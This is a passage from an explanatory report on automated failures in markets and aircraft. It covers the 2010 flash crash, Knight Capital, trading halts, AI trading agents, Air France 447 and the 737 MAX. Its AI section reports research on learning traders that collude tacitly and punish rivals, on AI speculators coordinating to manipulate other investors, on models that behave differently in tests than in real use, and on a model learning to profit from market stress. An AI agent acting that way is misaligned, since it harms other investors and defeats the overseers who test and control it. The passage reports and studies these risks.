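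Only 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day were high-frequency traders by Kirilenko and colleagues' definition. They traded very often but kept their holdings small. As a group they rarely held or owed more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. They did not panic, but their usual trading, though harmless on a calm day, can do damage in a crash.

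One such habit was to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, then post new offers at the next price. On the three days before 6 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that accepted a seller's standing offer, but 58% of those for the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On 6 May the second share fell to 39%, as other traders also rushed to buy the last contracts. The habit costs slower traders a little each time, and Kirilenko and colleagues argue that it discourages slower dealers from holding enough contracts to absorb a large sale. The researchers could not measure that cost directly, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data.

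The CFTC also suspected Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, and in 2015 it charged him with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May it changed the orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance that day and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year of home detention.

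An admission in a settlement is poor evidence about what caused a crash. The timing also counts against a direct effect, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order at the exchange's ten best prices on each side, to the millisecond. They found little or no relationship between imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price and later price movements. They considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, but couldn't rule out that some firms' algorithms responded to his orders, because nobody outside those firms knows how the algorithms worked.

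Aldrich and colleagues found that the fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash, but the Chicago exchange contested the official report, according to Fortune (2016). Kirilenko's team and the regulators agree on the trigger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regulators took part of their account from an early draft of the team's paper. Kyle and Obizhaeva's method, which explains much of the 1987 crash, predicts a fall of only 0.61% from the 2010 sale. They suggest that the unusually fast selling made the temporary fall larger.

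Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that links between markets also failed. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that prices for the same stock on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. A seller on one exchange could then reach only the buyers on that exchange. If so, the market available to the 2010 sale was much smaller than total trading volume suggested, which would help explain why the sale did so much damage. The evidence best supports the explanation that the crash came from a large, badly designed order in a market with fewer real buyers than its trading volume implied.

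### Knight Capital's missing counter

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, without a crash or a large order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight used a program called a router to divide each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To prepare for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.

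Knight had reused an old marker for orders to the new service. The marker started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and never deleted. That function once had a counter that stopped the server from sending more orders when the customer's order was complete. Sharon Feldman's brief on *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code and had not retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. The SEC found that it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares.

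In 2010 a positive feedback loop made a large sale worse. Knight's failure was instead the loss of a negative feedback loop, since the server no longer received the signal that should have slowed it down. Falling prices did not sustain the failure, so the router would have behaved the same way in a rising market.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem during trading, they guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran the old function too. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, which left the engineers little time to work out what the nine-year-old code was doing.

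### Crashes that last less than a second

Most sudden price movements are too small and short to make the news. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American stocks between 2006 and early 2011. In each, the price fell or rose at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. The pattern of sizes changed for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a switch from a market shared by people and machines to one with only machines, because people cannot react that quickly.

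Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. They studied such events in the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed them mainly to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell through several price levels on one exchange without waiting to check for better prices elsewhere. If few shares are on offer, one large sweep order can move a price ten times within milliseconds without any algorithm responding to another. Johnson's data show that many price movements begin and end before a person could intervene, but not that groups of machines caused them by reacting to one another.

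### Japan's fall in August 2024

Slower versions of the 1987 loop still occur. On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since October 1987, and it rose 10.2% the next day. After a rise in Japanese interest rates and weak American employment figures, investors began to sell assets they had bought with borrowed yen. The yen rose, which increased their losses, and lenders asked for more collateral, so investors had to sell more.

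On the same morning, the VIX jumped from 23 to more than 65 before the American stock market opened. A computer calculates this index from the prices of options on the S&P 500 to measure how much investors expect prices to swing. Analysts at the Bank for International Settlements traced much of the jump to dealers who had widened the gap between their buying and selling quotes for rarely traded options. The formula uses the midpoint of the two quotes, so the index can rise sharply when hardly anyone is trading. A fund that automatically sold stocks in response to the VIX would have been acting on a poor measurement. The loop died out in the United States this time, and the S&P 500 lost 3% that day while the VIX closed below 40.

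### Halts and price bands

The Brady task force recommended circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large price movement. American exchanges now halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20% they close until the next day. A halt gives slower investors time to notice low prices and place orders. With more buyers, each sale lowers the price by less, which reduces g.

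A market-wide halt does not help in a crash too small to trigger it. In May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell just over 9%. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks, which later developed into price bands. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades.

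The rebound in 2010 suggests that even a five-second pause can be enough to stop a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, each followed by an auction so that buyers return together. However, Aldrich and colleagues noticed that another problem ended at almost the same time. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, and soon after the pause the data feed began to label the old reports as late. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the rebound.

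Halts can also make investors sell sooner. An investor who expects trading to stop at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5%, while it is still possible, and those sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts at the start of January 2016, with a 15-minute break after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. On 4 and 7 January the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly. In March 2020 the American market hit its 7% threshold on four days but did not reach the next one, at 13%, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant magnet effect. The wider gap between the American thresholds may be part of the reason,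 although the two markets differ in many other ways.

Pausing trading in one security can disrupt the price of another. On 24 August 2015 American price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with the stocks it owns. With some of those stocks paused, dealers could not tell what the fund was worth or hedge their purchases, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. The bands can also fail. On 3 June 2024 a software fault in the system that publishes them led to pauses in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway shares appeared to trade at $185 instead of more than $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

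### Stopping a single firm

Halts act on a whole market or stock, so they would have done little about Knight. The controls for that kind of failure are pre-trade limits and kill switches. A pre-trade limit automatically rejects an order that is too large, too far from the current price or beyond the firm's credit. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. The SEC had required brokers to have risk controls since 2010, and it fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the controls Knight lacked, including one that would halt a system when it behaved abnormally. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have reduced them from $460 million to about $50 million.

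A trading limit has to block an order even if the trader wants to proceed. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The trader had dismissed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, most of which were visible only by scrolling. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European markets fell sharply for a few minutes. A firm limit on the size of the whole order would have been a better safeguard than relying on the trader to catch the error.

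A kill switch works well when the firm using it is the source of the problem, but it can worsen a shortage of buyers. On 6 May 2010, many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices were moving too fast for their data to be reliable. Each pause protected the firm but also removed its buy orders from the market.

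## AI agents in financial markets

The trading programs in the crashes of 1987 and 2010 followed rules people had written. An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can work out the trades itself from an instruction in ordinary English. By late 2026 few financial firms let agents do this, though most large ones used agents for other work.

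### What British firms have handed over

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about agents in detail. Of those 105, four in five had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year.

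| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | The person |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | The agent, inside limits set beforehand |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | The agent, but a person must approve certain actions |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | The agent, with little human involvement at the time |

A firm can appear in several rows. The 2% in the last row amounts to about two firms. At most 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or initiating payments, or expected to within the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

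These are percentages of firms, not trades. A handful of firms dominate the fastest trading, so a single large trading firm that adopted agents could matter more than dozens of small insurers. The answers were also self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence about the participants rather than the whole industry.

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such suppliers. Of the respondents, 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank can therefore strictly limit what an agent may do and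 still know little about how it will behave within those limits.

### An instruction instead of a rule

Portfolio insurance, the strategy behind much of the selling in the 1987 crash, was usefully predictable. Anyone who knew the formula could calculate how much a fund would sell after a 10% fall, and other traders did.

Suppose a manager instead tells an agent to "reduce risk if conditions deteriorate". The language model receives this sentence along with the day's prices, news and holdings, and produces text that includes an order. No fixed rule in the program links a 10% fall to a 20% sale. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so identical inputs might lead to a sale of 5% on one run and 15% on the next. The manager can estimate the response by running the agent through many simulated crashes, but the estimate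 holds only for that wording and that version of the model, so an update from the supplier could change how the agent responds.

The size of the response matters because it helps determine g, the strength of the feedback in a falling market. An agent could lower or raise g, and its code would not show which. In place of the selling program of 2010, which ignored prices, an agent might have noticed that buyers were disappearing and waited, lowering g. An agent could also read alarming news about the fall and sell more than any fixed rule would, raising g.

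A false news story or a forged company statement can change the trades of an AI agent that reads text. A trading rule that responds only to prices isn't affected until other traders believe the story and move prices by acting on it.

### Herding in the laboratory

Economists say traders are herding when they copy others against their own information. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They used a game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with financial professionals. In the game, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Traders act one after another. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

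The first trader to get a good hint values the asset at 70 and buys it for 50. The market maker, who sets the price, infers the hint from the purchase and raises the price to 70. If the next trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out, so that trader values the asset at 50 and should sell. The price already reflects the first trader's hint, so copying the purchase would count that hint twice.

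Herding makes sense when the price lags behind the information in earlier trades. Each good hint multiplies the odds of the high value by 7/3, and each bad hint divides them by 7/3. After two purchases, a third trader with a bad hint should still put the odds at 7 to 3 and value the asset at 70. If the market maker isn't sure that the buyers knew anything and has raised the price only to 60, the third trader should buy despite the bad hint. One version of the game gives the market maker this doubt.

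The professionals had acted rationally in 46% to 51% of their decisions, compared with 61% to 97% for the language models. The models mostly based their decisions on their own hints rather than the market trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by people following the crowd. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, the models could also be led to herd where herding was the best choice. They also showed some human biases and weren't perfectly rational.

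Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) found similar restraint in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. They had language models repeat a classic experiment in which people know an asset's underlying value but regularly bid its price far above it. The models kept the price close to the underlying value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which is a possible concern because a market needs some participants to buy when others want to sell.

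Instructions can make AI agents' trading more varied or more alike. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with a full order book and told language models to act as value investors, who buy what looks cheap, as momentum traders, who buy what is rising, or as market makers. The models kept to their assigned strategies. Even if every account used the same model, a market of value investors would tend to correct a fall in prices, while a market of momentum traders would deepen it. Lopez-Lira points out that similar prompts could produce correlated behaviour across many firms.

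### Why better models may act more alike

Agents' decisions can be correlated even if no agent copies another. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the number of sellers averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and a day with 30 sellers is almost impossible. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of 0.3, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to almost 17, and 30 sellers would not be unusual. A regulator who tested one agent at a time would miss this difference, because each agent has the same 10% chance of selling in both cases.

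Ross, So, Lo and co-authors reported in 2026 that correlated behaviour among models grows with their capability. A little arithmetic suggests why it might. Let two models answer a yes-or-no question about a company, such as whether it can repay its debts. If each is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Suppose two models independently choose between two options, and each picks the right one with probability q. When q is 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from two coin flips. When q is 0.95, they agree 90.5% of the time. Better models agree more often because there is only one right answer. Models that share training data will also tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the agreement further.

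Language models can copy other traders less than people do and still make more correlated trades, depending on the information they receive. Hansen and Lee, who found that language models herd less than people, gave each trader a separate hint, so traders who reasoned well often disagreed. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same central bank statement within a second of its release, and good reasoning then leads them to the same trade.

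Correlated decisions by AI agents do harm mainly when the information they share is false. If a bank really has lost billions, agents that all sell its shares at once quickly move the price to reflect the loss. If the report is a forgery, the same reasoning leads them to misprice the shares, and few traders are left to buy. More capable models may be better at spotting forgeries, but a convincing one would mislead more of them at once. Even true news can cause trouble if many funds must sell faster than buyers can arrive, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

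### How learning traders can form a cartel

Agents may also learn to avoid competing with each other. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this with simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The traders know an asset's true value and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell. They cannot communicate and are not told to cooperate.

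A simplified example with invented numbers shows what they gain by it. Two traders know that a share is worth 12p more than its price. Every 1,000 shares that either of them buys raises the price by 1p. If they buy x and y thousand shares, the first trader's profit, in units of £10, is

x · (12 − x − y).

If each trader does the best it can given the other's order, both buy 4,000 shares and earn £160. If both buy only 3,000, the price rises less and each earns £180. But in a single round, a trader that expects the other to buy 3,000 has no reason to hold back, because it can earn £202.50 by buying 4,500, leaving the other with £135.

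Repeated rounds change this, because a trader can respond to what happened last time. It cannot see its rival's order, but it can see the price, which rises by 6p when both traders hold back and by 7.5p when one cheats. Suppose each trader reacts to an unusually large rise by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next two rounds. Cheating then gains £22.50 once but costs £20 in each of those two rounds, so it no longer pays.

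The traders in the simulation find such a strategy through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation, such as after a normal price or after an unusual one. After each round it updates the entry for the order it has just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + ρ · best estimate for the next situation).

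The parameter α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. At first the program tries many orders at random. Over time it makes fewer random choices and mostly repeats the order with the highest estimate. If large orders tend to lead to an unusual price and then to poor profits, their estimates fall, and the program settles on smaller orders. Its rival learns to do the same from its own table.

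The threat of punishment works only if the traders can detect cheating from the price. When other investors' random trades move the price by several pence, the traders cannot tell whether a difference of 1.5p comes from cheating, and the threat fails. Dou and colleagues found that profits can stay above the competitive level even then, through a flaw in how the programs learn. They call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the flaw "artificial stupidity".

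The flaw arises because a program stops placing large orders after one happens to do badly, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate of their profit. When a large order happens to do well, the program places more of them, and the results soon correct the overestimate. Random price movements affect the profit on large orders more than on small ones, so large orders have more of these unlucky results. Programs with the same flaw therefore all shift towards small orders, and each earns more because the others have done the same.

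Other investors lose in both cases. In the example, the price should rise by 12p. Competing traders raise it by 8p but cooperating ones by only 6p, so other investors can learn less from the price about what the share is worth. Dou and colleagues also found that collusion reduces liquidity. Cartel law does little to restrain this behaviour because it usually targets agreements, and the programs never make one. Different safeguards would suit the two mechanisms. More varied learning methods could weaken a shared flaw, but they would not necessarily stop programs from learning to punish each other.

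Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) features Goldstein and Dou and covers newer research on agents that plan. It finds that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In a hypothetical example, speculators buy a £100 share until its price reaches £102. The rise attracts followers, who push the price to £106, and the speculators sell to them before it drops back. Trading ahead of such investors is an old tactic that people used against the portfolio insurers in 1987. Coordination would make it more powerful, because a speculator that sells too early spoils the plan for the rest. This manipulation moves prices too far, whereas the traders in the earlier work kept them from moving enough.

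### From the simulation to the market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs setting the prices of goods could learn to keep prices high and punish price cuts, but only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. A real firm would run out of patience or money before then, and market conditions would change in the meantime. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then have learned to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones might behave differently.

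Language models weaken this objection because they start with a lot of knowledge about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far above it the prices were. Pricing a product is simpler than trading a share, though, because a seller can see exactly what its rival charges.

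Critics can also object that two or three identical traders are a poor model of a market with thousands. The difference in number is less important than it seems, since only 16 of the accounts that traded the E-mini on the day of the 2010 crash belonged to high-frequency traders. The assumption that traders are identical is harder to defend, because real firms use different methods and keep them secret. It will become more realistic if most firms start renting models from the same few suppliers.

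Tests of language models can be unreliable because the training data may include the answers. A model asked to trade through March 2020 may have been trained on accounts of how that month ended, and published papers describe the standard laboratory games. A high score for rationality may therefore partly reflect memorization. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

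Evidence of collusion by programs in real markets is scarce, and the best comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied these stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, and they could not see how the software chose prices. Their result makes collusion by programs plausible outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that trading agents collude.

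### Concern at the central banks

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She worried that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers would make prices swing more in a crisis, particularly if they drifted from the goals their owners had set. She also thought it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. That is hard to dispute where agents act within milliseconds, so most of the control has to come from limits set in advance.

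In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system, had raised a related possibility in April 2025, that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely.

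In its own November assessment, the committee is less worried about the present. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. It also notes that trouble could arise even if every agent does what its owner intended. The survey results support the view that use is limited, at least for the firms that answered.

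On 16 November, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he agreed firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. But he was concerned that traders might come to rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, so that a shared flaw or a manipulated input would disrupt the whole market. He also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

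Reuters reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices, so the figure is weak evidence of alarm about trading agents.

Barr and the committee both extended the argument to bank deposits. A customer's agent might detect a better interest rate, or signs that a bank is in trouble, and move the money at once. If many agents did this together, a bank run could be over within minutes, leaving the bank and its regulators little time to respond. Barr said large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation the bank could verify. The Hong Kong newspaper article *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, from 信報, reports that he called for checks that the customer has consented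 to the specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a run triggered by AI agents unlikely any time soon. Inertia has given banks what Perrow calls slack, because a customer who takes a week to move an account gives the bank a week to raise cash. An agent that saves the customer this effort removes the slack, which makes the banking system more tightly coupled even if no bank changes its procedures.

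### Project Logos and a halt for faulty AI

The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent cause herding. Their experiment, Project Logos, has agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated financial market. A parliamentary committee had earlier accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened with AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank responded in April 2026 by saying it was already running scenarios and simulations, and that tests with other countries' authorities would focus on herding.

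In a simulation, unlike in a real market, researchers can give every agent the same model and then different models, or keep the models and change the instructions, and see which change makes the agents sell together. The Bank has previously run exercises in which real firms said how they would respond to a crisis, learned how the others had responded and then responded again. Agents can repeat such an exercise thousands of times. In late November, Business Quarter described the project as an ongoing investigation and reported no findings.

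Breeden said the work could also examine possible remedies. One is to include public goals in an agent's objective, for instance by having it maximise profit minus a penalty for selling into a falling market. A firm that set a high penalty would lose business to one that set none, much as no single trading firm can stop competing on speed, so this would probably need a common rule.

Another possible remedy is a guardrail "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question to explore, without giving a design. Existing market-wide halts respond to a fall in prices, whatever its cause. A halt aimed at faulty AI would need some way to recognise the fault and would ideally act before prices fell far enough to trigger the existing halts.

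One difficulty is knowing which orders to block. European rules require trading firms to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but the label doesn't show which company's language model the algorithm uses. Regulators would need a current list of the models behind each trading system, and many firms would have to get that information from their suppliers.

Correctly identifying and blocking orders from agents that share a faulty model could still make a crash worse if those agents also supply many of the buy orders. A single firm's kill switch can have the same effect. Stopping all trading avoids this problem but also stops firms whose systems work properly.

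The authorities would also have to tell a fault from a sound reaction to bad news, since both can look like hundreds of agents selling the same shares in the same second. Telling them apart requires checking whether the news is true, which could easily take longer than the 13 minutes in which the E-mini fell in 2010. A short automatic pause triggered by the price would give the authorities some of that time. If they found a fault, they could then halt particular models for longer.

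## Automatic control of aircraft and power grids

When automatic control fails in an aircraft or a power grid, a person or another system must take over at once, because an airliner can't stop in mid-air and a grid has to balance supply and demand every second. An exchange can stop trading while people work out what has gone wrong.

### What the flight computers decide

An autopilot steers towards targets the pilots select, such as a heading and an altitude, and continually calculates how far to move the control surfaces. On the Airbus A330, a second system, autothrust, sets the engine power. Pilots can switch off both and fly by hand, but the A330 is fly-by-wire, so computers still calculate how the control surfaces should move.

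Those computers also provide flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle produces more lift up to a point, but beyond it the air stops following the wing's surface, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. In the A330's usual control mode, called normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back.

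The A330's protection against a high angle of attack needs an accurate airspeed. An aircraft measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which the pressure rises as the aircraft flies faster. The A330 has three airspeed systems, and its flight-control computers use the middle reading. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers can't determine which is right, so they reject both and switch to a mode called alternate law. This mode has no protection against a high angle of attack, only an audible stall warning.

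### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

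At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust, and the computers switched to alternate law. The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At the speed it had been flying, an aircraft loses about a sixth of its speed by climbing 3,000 feet on momentum alone, and drag slows it further. The copilot's colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

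The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot selected full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The captain returned a minute and a half after the disconnection, but he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout, and the original airspeed fault had cleared within about a minute.

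Nobody can know what the pilots were thinking, but the recordings show that the aircraft's systems gave them little help. No message on the cockpit's central display clearly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed, and no instrument showed the angle of attack. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, so they may not have taken it in. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back in a different mode. When the stall warning began, the bars showed a command to climb at 1,400 feet a minute.

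The copilot may also have thought he was flying too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn to fear excessive speed. An A330 shakes before it stalls, but some of their training material wrongly linked this shaking to excessive speed as well. If he had not registered the switch to alternate law, he may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which had been true until a minute earlier.

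The design of the stall warning then made recovery harder. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and silence the warning. The measured speed dropped below that limit during the fall, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

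Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at altitude without straying far from their flight path, so an abrupt handover to the pilots does not always end in a crash. BEA found that these cases had reassured the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities. They worked on replacing the probes but did not treat crews' repeated failure to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure as a danger. Neither copilot on flight 447 had practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude.

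When the computers handed control to the copilots, the aircraft was close to its altitude limit and had less protection than a moment before. A more gradual handover might have saved it. The instruments that measure pitch and roll don't depend on the Pitot probes, so in principle a computer could have held the nose, wings and engine power steady for a minute while the ice cleared.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

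In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software kept control when it should have given it up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, after six minutes, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counteract this, Boeing added a program called MCAS that lowered the nose by turning the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was misaligned, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The pilots could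 raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after they released the switch.

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. A US House committee found that Boeing had concealed it from pilots, though Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called the report partisan. AVweb's *Lion Air* summarises supporting conclusions from Indonesian investigators, including inadequate documentation for pilots and wrong assumptions by Boeing about how crews would respond. The investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's performance when faced with many alerts.

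Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the tail's electric motor. On the flight before the first crash, another crew had done this on the same aircraft and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail with the hand wheel. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Even pilots who knew about the software needed a way to take over that still worked once the fault had developed.

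A computer with three sensors can usually identify which one is wrong. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty sensor, and with one, it can't detect the fault at all. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The new version stays off if they disagree. The pilots then have to fly without it, as the Air France crew had to fly without stall protection, but MCAS matters much less to ordinary flight than the A330's protections do.

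### How a relay moves the strain

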